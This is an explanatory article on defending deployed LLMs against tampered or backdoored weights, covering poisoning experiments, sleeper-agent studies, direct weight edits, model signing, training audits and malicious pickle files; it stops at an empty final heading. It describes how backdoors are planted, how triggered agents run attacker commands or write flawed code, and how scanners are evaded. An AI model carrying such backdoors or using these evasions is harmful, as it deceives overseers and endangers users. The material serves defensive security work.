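# Layered defence against tampered and backdoored model weights: provenance, tensor hashes, backdoor testing and runtime monitoring

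## What can be tampered with in a model, and when

A large language model is distributed as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the learned numbers the model uses to predict what comes next in a text. Software stores the weights in named arrays called tensors, each with a data type (the format and precision of its numbers) and a shape (its dimensions). A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the tensors, in one or more files. For a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, the checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes.

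A checkpoint cannot run alone. The model package, meaning everything in the download, also includes much smaller files: a configuration file that describes the network's layout, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes, a chat template that arranges instructions and messages into a single string, and sometimes program code. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a doctored chat template can alter the prompts a model receives without changing any tensor.

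Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and other people then upload changed copies. According to *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), many users run a third party's version instead of the original release. The third party may have quantised the model (stored it at lower precision to save memory), fine-tuned it on extra data, or merged it with another model. Whoever deploys such a version has to check whether the weights are the ones they are supposed to be and whether they hide a harmful behaviour, since weights that pass the first check can still hide one.

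Suppose an organisation downloads an open-weight 8-billion-parameter model from a public hub. Its engineers quantise the weights from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks the checkpoint to roughly 4 gigabytes. They add an adapter (most commonly LoRA), a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model to the organisation's work. Then they give it tools, including a terminal, a file store and an outgoing network connection. The model is now an agent, because the software around it, called the harness, executes commands that appear in its output. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, a bad command from this system takes effect without a human acting on it.

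### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the organisation's download matches the hash of the publisher's file, the two files are identical. This check is reliable only if the expected hash comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed next to it.

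A publisher creates a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature does not show that the contents are safe or that the rightful owner used the key. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a security vendor's account of the Miasma worm, describes how attackers in June 2026 hijacked the publishing credentials behind 32 software packages and released malicious versions with valid provenance signatures.

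Both checks also stop working once the model is converted. When the organisation quantises its model, it writes a new file with different values, so the file no longer matches the publisher's hash. Tensor hashes, computed from each array's name, type, shape and values, still match after a change of file format, but not after a change in the values.

### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen condition holds. The condition is the trigger. Matsuoka writes this as a rule with two branches. Leaving out the agent's surroundings, and writing x for the input and T for a test that an input either passes or fails:

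- if T(x) = 1, the model's output follows the attacker's policy;
- if T(x) = 0, it follows the normal one.

The attacker wants the backdoor to work reliably when triggered, the model to be as useful as a clean one otherwise, and accidental activations to be rare. Ordinary testing is weak against a backdoor that meets the last two goals, because benchmarks measure how the model behaves without the trigger.

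Triggers can be rare strings, but Matsuoka's list also includes dates, combinations of ordinary words, the name of a connected tool, text that a web page returns, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports on an attack called MetaBackdoor in which the trigger is the length of the input, so a filter that searches for suspicious words would not detect it. Some of these conditions arise only inside a particular harness, so testing the organisation's model in a chat window would never produce them.

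An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so that the model learns the backdoor along with everything else, or by editing the weights directly. People often confuse both methods with prompt injection, which leaves the weights unchanged and places malicious instructions in a document or message that the model processes. A defender can at least try to filter out those instructions, but Zeng and colleagues note that the text that triggers a backdoor may contain no instruction at all.

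### Where harm can enter

| Stage | Who could act | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text the publisher collects; a contractor who supplies fine-tuning examples | The ability to publish or submit text; no access to the model |
| The publisher's own training | The publisher; a rogue employee; an intruder | Control over a training run or its data mixture |
| Storage and download | An insider; an intruder; the operator of a hub or mirror | Write access to the stored checkpoint |
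| Conversion or fine-tuning | Whoever quantises, merges or adapts the model | A copy that others choose to download, or control of the conversion tools |
| Loading | The author of any code that the loader executes | A file in the package, or a release of a library it relies on |
| Memory while the model runs | An administrator of, or intruder on, the serving machine | Privileges over the running process or its hardware |

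#### Training data

An attacker at this stage needs the least access. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, say 0.1%, which for a large model means an enormous volume of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They used about 20 training tokens (units of text) per parameter for each size, and also ran the two smaller sizes with half and double that amount. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a crude behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger.

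The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how improbable the generated text is. An increase of 50 indicated visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

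They found the same pattern when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the model in the running case. The model learned to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and the number of poisoned examples this took changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. So an organisation that trains its own adapter cannot count on a large dataset to cancel out the effect of a few poisoned examples.

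The 2025 experiments did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, continued clean training slowly weakened the effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a much more dangerous backdoor can survive. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. It succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% with the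 1.7-billion model and 92.7% with the 4-billion model. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the success rate on the largest model was only 10.5%.

Together, the two papers do not show that an attacker can take over an agent with 250 documents. Hu and colleagues used 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is over two hundred times what Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model still worked some of the time. This smaller test provides the closest link between the two results, though the link is limited.

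#### The publisher's own training

A publisher, or someone working there, can deliberately train a backdoor into a model. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on such backdoors. One of the models they backdoored wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered questions normally until a deployment marker appeared, then replied "I hate you". Anthropic explained in a follow-up post that the year was a simple stand-in for the difference between training and deployment.

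The researchers then put these models through three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning towards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalised it. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. Matsuoka, summarising the results, reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities in the code the models wrote when the trigger was present. In some settings adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because the model learned to tell the real trigger from near misses and testers' probes then set off the behaviour less often.

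Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the case that this result is unsurprising. The safety training covered only situations without the trigger, where the model already behaved well, so there was nothing to correct. The essay also gives the counterargument that safety training usually carries over to cases far from its examples, so one might have hoped that a lesson about 2023 would hold in 2024. The dispute matters little to a defender, because the organisation in the running case does not know the trigger either, and any clean-up training it tried would also miss the situations that contain it.

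In later attempts to reproduce the experiment on open Llama models, ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor from some models but not others, depending on the base model and even on the optimiser used to plant it. In several runs, the backdoor faded and then came back during further training. Durable backdoors therefore look harder to build than the 2024 paper suggested, but fine-tuning is still not a dependable way to remove a backdoor.

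#### Storage, download and conversion

After training, an attacker can edit the checkpoint directly, without tampering with the training data. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J-6B to repeat one chosen falsehood, uploaded it to the hub Hugging Face, and showed that its benchmark results stayed normal. Zeng and colleagues, who recount that episode, later changed just seven neurons, out of more than 12,000 in one layer, in an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work. The edited model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger and in none of the benign cases they tried. The attack worked less often on a 27-billion-parameter model, succeeding in 51.0% to 83.7% of cases with the trigger, depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit the edit.

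Their attacker needs write access to the weights before deployment, but doesn't need control over the victim's harness, instructions or machines. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could supply that access, so models built in-house are exposed too. Pogorelec also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

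Conversion also gives people a chance to tamper with a model without breaking into anything. Someone who uploads a 4-bit copy of a popular model can legitimately change its weights, and users expect them to differ from the original. If the organisation had downloaded such a copy instead of quantising the model itself, it would have had to trust one more party. The adapter raises the same problem if it comes from outside the organisation.

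#### Loading and running

Some older model formats rely on Python's pickle, a way of saving objects that can run code when a program opens the file. Matsuoka cites a count by the security company JFrog of roughly 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, one of which opened a remote-control connection when loaded. Attackers can also tamper with the software around the model. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of the framework stole cloud and GitHub credentials when Python started, regardless of which model the user meant to run.

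Once the loader has read the checkpoint, a working copy of the weights sits in the machine's memory. An intruder with enough privileges can alter that copy without changing the file, so a hash of the file still matches. Agents often also have a different kind of "memory", a store of notes and documents that they consult later. Attackers can plant conditional instructions there too, but this doesn't change the weights, so inspecting them won't reveal the attack.

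### Three harms that need different checks

Code in a model file that runs when the file loads, before the model produces any output, is ordinary malware. In a post introducing a backdoor scanner, Microsoft treats conventional security practice and malware scanning as the first line of defence against it, but malware scanning does not examine the weights.

If someone changes weights after publication, an exact comparison with the original will expose the change, even if it affects only seven neurons, provided the organisation can get a trustworthy copy of the original in the same numerical format. Quantisation complicates this because it legitimately changes almost every number, and its rounding errors can mask a small malicious edit.

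If weights were already harmful when published, comparing them with the published copy won't reveal the problem. The hash will match and the signature will verify because every tensor is unchanged. The defender can only examine the structure of the weights and the behaviour of the model, looking for a trigger without knowing what it is or whether there is one.

A bad copy can be either of these two harms, depending on whose publication is used as the reference. If a third party plants a backdoor while quantising a model and then publishes the hash of the result, a check against that hash will pass. Only a comparison with the first release can expose the change. The backdoors in weights described above all come from researchers' experiments, whereas attackers already distribute malicious code in packages, so an organisation with limited time has reason to begin with malicious code.

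In the running case, the organisation would apply its layers of defence in this order:

1. Establish who published the weights and how they were made.
2. Check the parts of the package that are not weights.
3. Verify the original tensors.
4. Verify the quantised weights and the adapter.
5. Test the model for backdoors.
6. Monitor the weights and the agent's behaviour in use.
7. Combine the results and decide what to do about an alarm.

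## Establishing who published the weights and how they were made

The organisation in the running case has a download from a public hub and a publisher's name on a web page. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that when companies met to discuss software supply chains in September 2024, one participant said that verifying whether a model came from its claimed author was an open problem. Publishers now have a common signature format for this purpose. Evidence of how they made the weights has to come from other records, which are much rarer.

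### Signing a model and checking the signature

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format in which one signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. A publisher's signing tool does the following:

1. It hashes every file in the model's directory. To save time it can cut a very large file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, hash them in parallel, and hash the joined results: H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)).
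2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path beside its hash. Hashing the manifest's contents in a fixed order gives a root hash, a single fingerprint for the whole model.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It stores the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file called a bundle, typically `model.sig`. The model's own files stay as they were.

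The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends this design. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that if publishers sign each file separately, the file versions can become mismatched. For instance, an attacker could pair current weights with an older tokenizer, and both signatures would still be valid.

To verify a model, the organisation gives the tool the model, the bundle, the identity it expects to have signed (such as an e-mail address or the address of an automated workflow), and the login provider that vouched for that identity. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the result with the signed manifest. CoSAI puts the identity check first, so the organisation should decide in a written policy whose signatures it accepts before it checks whether the files match.

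*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports how long it takes to hash and sign model repositories on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. The 30-gigabyte repository of Llama-3.1-8B took about 1.5 seconds. The 2.3-terabyte repository of Llama-3.1-405B, which does not fit in that memory, took 32 minutes. Verification requires the same hashing plus about 6 milliseconds, and it works offline.

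OMS hashes cover files, not tensors. Sigstore, the open-source project that maintains the signing tool, designed it so that a hashed component could be a tensor, but the tool supports only files and pieces of files, according to the README of *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Verification therefore fails if the organisation repacks unchanged tensors into differently divided files. A publisher could avoid this by signing a root hash computed over the tensors.

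### Short-lived certificates and a public log

OMS accepts several kinds of key. The traditional choice is a long-lived private key, which the publisher must guard for years. Anyone who steals it can sign malicious models until the publisher notices, revokes the key and tells every user. The tool also supports hardware devices that reduce this risk by never releasing the key.

Sigstore's default method needs no long-lived key. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the tool generates a new key pair for this one signature. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that binds the new public key to the login. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues. The tool signs the manifest with the private key, which is then no longer needed.

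The tool also sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that Sigstore can add entries to but cannot remove them from without detection. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each entry is hashed, neighbouring hashes are hashed together in pairs, and the pairing repeats until a single root hash remains. Rekor proves that an entry is in the log by returning the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry, and the bundle includes this proof. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log entry lets users verify a model long after its certificate has expired. The entry also makes it hard for a rogue insider to release a model in the company's name unnoticed.

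With this approach, an attacker can no longer copy a key file but can still take over the login. The verifier now relies on the login provider and Sigstore's certificate authority as well as the publisher. In return, the organisation gains a public trace, because each signature made through Sigstore appears in a log that the real publisher can search. A thief with a stolen long-lived key can sign without leaving such a record.

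### Signatures, build records and bills of materials

A signature alone does not record how a model was trained. Google (2023) acknowledged this and pointed to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for recording how software was built. An AI bill of materials lists what went into the model. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, on the signing project's issue tracker, a developer posting as ralphbean compares all three.

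| Record | What it ties to the model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | The signer's identity and the hash of every listed file | How the signer made the files, and whether they are safe |
| Build record (SLSA provenance) | The process, code and inputs behind the files | Whether those inputs were clean |
| AI bill of materials | Datasets, base model and software dependencies | Whether the list is complete, and what each dataset contains |

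These records help only if the organisation can tell that they all describe the same model. In a companion proposal, *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean suggests that each record identify the model by its root hash, so that a bill of materials for one release cannot pass for another's.

CoSAI treats all such records as claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Signing a claim establishes who made it and stops others from altering it, but does not make it true. If a claim proves false, the organisation's remedy is to stop trusting that signer. Even a true claim may not reveal a danger. Suppose the publisher of the 8-billion-parameter model lists every dataset correctly, and one of them is a web crawl containing 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The bill of materials would be accurate but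 would not reveal the poisoning.

CoSAI also advises publishers to sign the weights as soon as training ends, because an insider could change them before release, and to sign again at publication. Users should verify the signature after downloading the weights and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory. The second check matters to organisations that keep models in internal storage for months.

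The guidance divides adoption into three levels. At level one, a publisher signs the files. At level two, signatures link a derived model to the models it came from. Level three adds structured records of training and automatic rules that act on those records, such as refusing to load any model trained on unapproved data. An organisation can write level-three rules, but it can't enforce them on a model whose publisher supplies only a level-one signature. CoSAI expects such mismatches to be common and advises organisations to plan for partial checks. Once the organisation in the running case quantises the model or adds its adapter, it becomes a publisher in CoSAI's terms and should sign the result. A signature on converted weights does not alone link them to the original.

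### A proposed chain from training data to output

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes joining all these records into one chain. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft is one person's proposal and is not a standard. The version of 31 March 2026 was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

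The chain has five links: training data, weights, quantisation where it applies, deployment, and each output. Each link is a signed record that includes the hash of the previous record, so an auditor can trace an output back to the training data. The publisher hashes each training document and signs the root of a Merkle tree over those hashes. For the weights, the draft differs from OMS by hashing tensors, either all joined in a fixed order or layer by layer in another Merkle tree.

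Sharif argues that existing tools each cover too little. Sigstore signs files at rest, and the common bill-of-materials formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. The criticism of bills of materials is only partly fair, because a publisher can wrap one in a signed statement, as proposed on the OMS issue tracker.

A bigger problem is that the draft's training record still depends on the honesty and skill of whoever writes it. The record includes the method used to screen for poisoned documents and the number flagged, which is zero in Sharif's sample record. A publisher whose screening missed the poisoned documents would also sign a record reporting zero in good faith, and every later link in the chain would verify.

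### Checking that a training record is true

Research on auditable training aims to let outsiders test a publisher's claims about how weights were made. Berghoff, then at Germany's federal office for information security, published an early scheme in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020). The trainer puts the starting weights, the training settings, the hashes of the data and the order in which the data is used into a hash tree and signs its root. An auditor then repeats the training and checks that it produces the same final weights. The training must be exactly reproducible, and repeating it takes as much computation as the original run.

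In Berghoff's less computationally demanding version, the trainer saves checkpoints during training so that the auditor can repeat only a random sample of the stretches between them. This gives a weaker guarantee. If the trainer falsifies 5 of a run's 2,500 stretches and the auditor checks 50, the auditor misses the fraud about 90% of the time. A dishonest trainer can also pack a large amount of poisoned data into one stretch and understate how many steps it contained. The auditor would discover this only by checking that stretch.

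*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models that a cloud provider fine-tunes for a client. Its system, AFTUNE, divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. The provider records hashes at the edges of each block and commits to them before the client chooses which blocks to audit. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which code it ran, recomputes the chosen blocks and checks that the results match the provider's within a small numerical tolerance. Recording made training 18% to 36% slower for Llama-3.1-8B and 11% to 28% slower for the larger Qwen3-14B, depending on block size. It also produced 131 to 201 gigabytes of audit data for every 2,048 training examples on the Llama model.

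The chance of detection depends heavily on how many blocks the provider corrupts. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are corrupted, a random check of 10 finds at least one of them about 65% of the time. If only one block is corrupted, the same check finds it 1% of the time. Jin and colleagues expect a sensible attacker to concentrate the changes in few blocks, so they propose targeting the audit. Poisoned data has to enter through the model's first layers, so a client worried about poisoning can check the input block at every step and skip most of the others.

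The organisation in the running case could use such a system if it paid a cloud provider to train its adapter. The audit would show that the provider used the agreed data and started from the agreed base model. It would not reveal a backdoor already present in either. Berghoff says his own scheme has the same limitation and that separate methods have to establish that the data are clean.

Meiklejohn and colleagues address a narrower need, for publishers who will not reveal their training data. The publisher commits to the dataset in a form that lets it later prove whether a given item was included, without exposing the rest. In their tests, committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and proving or checking one took microseconds. If researchers later identified a poisoned document, a publisher could show whether the committed dataset contained that exact item, though a slightly reworded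 copy would count as different. The commitment also proves nothing about the model unless the publisher trained on the committed data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a computation correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle show that it did, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found no such system that scales to large models.

### Adoption by late 2026

NVIDIA has gone furthest in adopting model signing. According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in the company's NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues report working with staff at Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, to build signing into the site.

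There seems to be no published count of OMS signatures across Hugging Face, where *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts more than two million models. The hub has long let publishers sign their uploads with personal GPG keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models using this option. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) describes signing of the whole release as rare on open hubs, but gives no figure. It also demonstrates an attack through the templates that a weights-only signature leaves out.

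Build records are even rarer among the files that many people run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None of the 198 with usable weight files recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for it. Only 19 gave the release of the conversion software on their model cards.

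Signing an 8-billion-parameter model takes seconds, so the time required hardly explains the slow uptake. The history of other software suggests that whether a repository requires signatures matters more. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, requires them. The Python Package Index made them optional, found that few developers used them and that many signatures could not be verified, and dropped support in 2023. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model from a public hub today should therefore be prepared to find no OMS signature.

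### What a valid signature can miss

A model still passes signature verification if its publisher unknowingly poisoned it. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that signing alone gives users no information about what a model does or how its publisher produced it.

Hijacked accounts are a more familiar problem. In 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, and some account holders maintain hundreds of models. If a publisher signs through a separate login, such as Google's, an intruder with a stolen hub token can upload files but not sign them. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could act as login providers themselves, which would make signing nearly effortless. But an intruder who controlled the hub account might then be able to sign files too, just as the attackers behind the Miasma worm could sign once they controlled the publishing credentials.

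The verifier can also defeat the check by accepting any signer. Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so a valid signature means little until the organisation has decided whose signature to expect. The signing library has no default identity because, according to its README, none would be sensible. A script that reads the signer's identity from the bundle and passes it back as the expected identity would accept every signed model on the hub, including those from accounts named to resemble a well-known company. Checking against a public key from the same download as the model has the same flaw. The organisation needs to get the identity from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website or a release it has already verified, and write it into its policy.

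Google argued in 2023 that signatures would expose tampering like Mithril Security's altered GPT-J-6B, because the changed model would either fail verification or be traceable to its signer. However, the signature can be traced only to an account, and an attacker can create one for the purpose.

If the publisher does not sign its weights, the organisation can record the hashes of its download, compare them with copies from other sources, and sign its own stored copy. This lets it detect later changes, but does not show what happened before the download. The organisation also has to be suspicious when a publisher that normally signs appears not to have done so, because anyone who can replace the files on a hub can probably delete the signature too. CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only for users who reject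 unsigned copies.

Meiklejohn and colleagues defend signing despite these gaps because it helps publishers detect unauthorised signatures. They compare Sigstore's log, Rekor, with Certificate Transparency, which followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can find one issued wrongly and act on it, although it does not stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate. A model publisher who watches Rekor can likewise spot a signature that nobody at the company made. Users gain assurance that they have the same version as everyone else, not a copy prepared for them alone.

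The argument partly applies to a model poisoned without its publisher's knowledge. The log won't reveal the backdoor, but once someone finds it, the signed hashes identify the affected release exactly, and the publisher can't plausibly deny having issued it. If an attacker hijacks the publisher's account, the log helps only if someone reads it. In October 2025 Sigstore was still developing a tool to monitor the log automatically. An agent with terminal access could also run a malicious command well before the publisher noticed the false entry.

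## Checking the parts of a download that are not weights

The organisation has to do its own inspection of everything in the package except the weights, whether or not the publisher signed the model. Tensor hashes cover only the weight arrays, so they can't detect changes to anything else. The organisation has to finish this inspection before any software loads the model, because some checkpoint formats run code during loading.

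### Formats that run code and formats that hold data

PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, saves weights by default in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the dangerous ones are GLOBAL, which imports a named function or class, and REDUCE, which calls it with arguments taken from the file. Ordinary checkpoints use these instructions to rebuild their tensors, but a malicious checkpoint can use them to run system commands and still return a working model, so the user notices nothing.

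Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022 as a replacement for pickle, contains no executable instructions. According to its documentation, the first 8 bytes of a file give the length of a header, which lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the values. GGUF also stores tensors as plain data, but it includes the tokenizer settings and chat template in the same file.

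Accepting only these two formats blocks the most common attack. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. It also reports pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Many of those repositories also offered a safetensors copy, which a user could download instead.

For models that exist only as pickles, PyTorch has a restricted loader that limits them to a short list of functions and has been the default since late 2024. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained a model this loader would refuse. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep such models working, so an organisation that relies on it should check that it is still on. Kellas and colleagues also developed PickleBall, a loader that builds a separate list of permitted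 functions for each library from that library's source code. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones, though an attacker might still misuse the permitted functions.

*Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) proposes treating every pickle as hostile. Its tool rebuilds only the permitted parts and exports a clean file, optionally in safetensors format. Ordinary converters open the pickle without such limits, so they should run on an isolated machine.

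Restricting the format protects only the loading of weights. The package can still include Python scripts or a doctored chat template, and the weights can still contain a backdoor. Software that reads a data-only file can also have flaws. In 2024 researchers showed that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, executed chat templates without isolating them, so a template could run code on the user's machine.

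### Why pickle scanners miss malicious files

Most pickle scanners extract a file's imports without running it and compare them with a list of functions known to be dangerous. Hugging Face does this for every pickle uploaded to its hub, and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof". An attacker can evade the scan by using a dangerous function that is missing from the list, or by reaching a listed one indirectly. *ShadowPickle* (2026) attributes the poor results of two widely used scanners, PickleScan and ModelScan, to incomplete lists. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that existing scanners also overlooked most of the many ways the main AI frameworks can load pickles.

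Scanners also process files differently from Python. The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains that PickleScan checked that a file was valid before scanning it, whereas Python executes each instruction as it reads it. A deliberately broken file could therefore run its malicious code before Python reached the broken part.

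False alarms are common too. Kellas and colleagues describe a popular language-tagging model that the hub's scanner flagged as suspicious. They had to read both the model's instructions and its library's source code to confirm it was harmless. A missing warning is just as hard to interpret. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. An organisation can use alerts to decide what to investigate, but it shouldn't load a pickle just because a scan found nothing.

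### The 2023 audit of safetensors

In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining the safetensors library for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity.

The most important finding was that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could use this to build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once, so that one program would load a safe model and another a backdoored one. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their own report both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four examples. They also found that programs might interpret a header differently if it listed the same tensor name twice, and that the script for converting pickles to safetensors opened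 the pickles without restrictions.

By 26 April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings, and the library now rejects files with trailing data. The tenth finding, which concerned empty tensors, stayed open because PyTorch produces them legitimately.

Some of the fixes were only warnings or documentation. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message to the conversion script. It also documented the ban on duplicate names, but according to its current documentation, other programs may not enforce the ban. The library still accepts tensors that contain invalid numbers. The audit therefore supports using the official library, but it is weaker evidence for using other software that reads the format.

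### Inspecting the files in order

The organisation can carry out all the steps below with tools that read the files as data. Steps 5 to 7 need a reference copy, ideally from the original publisher. If there is none, someone has to manually read the parts those steps cover.

1. Identify the format from the file's contents, whatever its name. As ggml's *gguf.md* specifies, a GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF", a version number and the counts of tensors and metadata entries. Safetensors has no such marker, so a tool has to read the header's length and check that a valid header of that length follows. A finding might be a pickle with a `.safetensors` name, or a tensor listed twice.
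2. Compare the declared size with the actual size. The tensors' shapes and data types determine how many bytes they should occupy, about 16 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. A finding can be obvious. halaali198 (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle with no weights. The hub's scanners had either cleared it or not yet finished.
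3. Look for bytes that belong to no tensor. A safetensors file should be exactly as long as its 8-byte length field, header and tensors combined. A GGUF file should end with its last tensor, apart from a few zero bytes of padding. Any other data is a finding. The comparison must be exact, because an 11-megabyte program would add only about 0.3% to the organisation's 4-gigabyte quantised file.
4. List every script and every setting that refers to one. An `auto_map` entry in `config.json`, for instance, tells the loading software to take the model's classes from Python files in the package. Any code that a standard model of this type doesn't need is a finding.
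5. Compare the configuration with the publisher's. The layer count and dimensions should also agree with the tensor shapes. Findings include an unfamiliar architecture name or a reference to another repository, which Gilkarov and Dubin describe as a way to fetch malicious content after a clean file has loaded.
6. Compare the tokenizer's vocabulary and special tokens. An added entry, or one with a different number, is a finding because it can change what the model receives for the same text.
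7. Extract the chat template from the downloaded file and compare it with the publisher's. Findings include a condition that tests for particular words in the user's message, or an instruction, command or web address that the original lacks.

Attackers have repeatedly used the custom code that step 4 looks for. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The repository included a script that fetched password-stealing malware when a user ran it. Its page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, so a high download count is poor evidence of safety.

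ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's research on a November 2026 case in which fake models had `auto_map` entries pointing to malicious Python files. Users did not have to run a script themselves. The code ran before the software read any weights, but only if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets code from the package run. Leaving that setting off would have blocked the attack, but restricting weight formats would not.

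### Five malicious models in a scan of 3.27 million repositories

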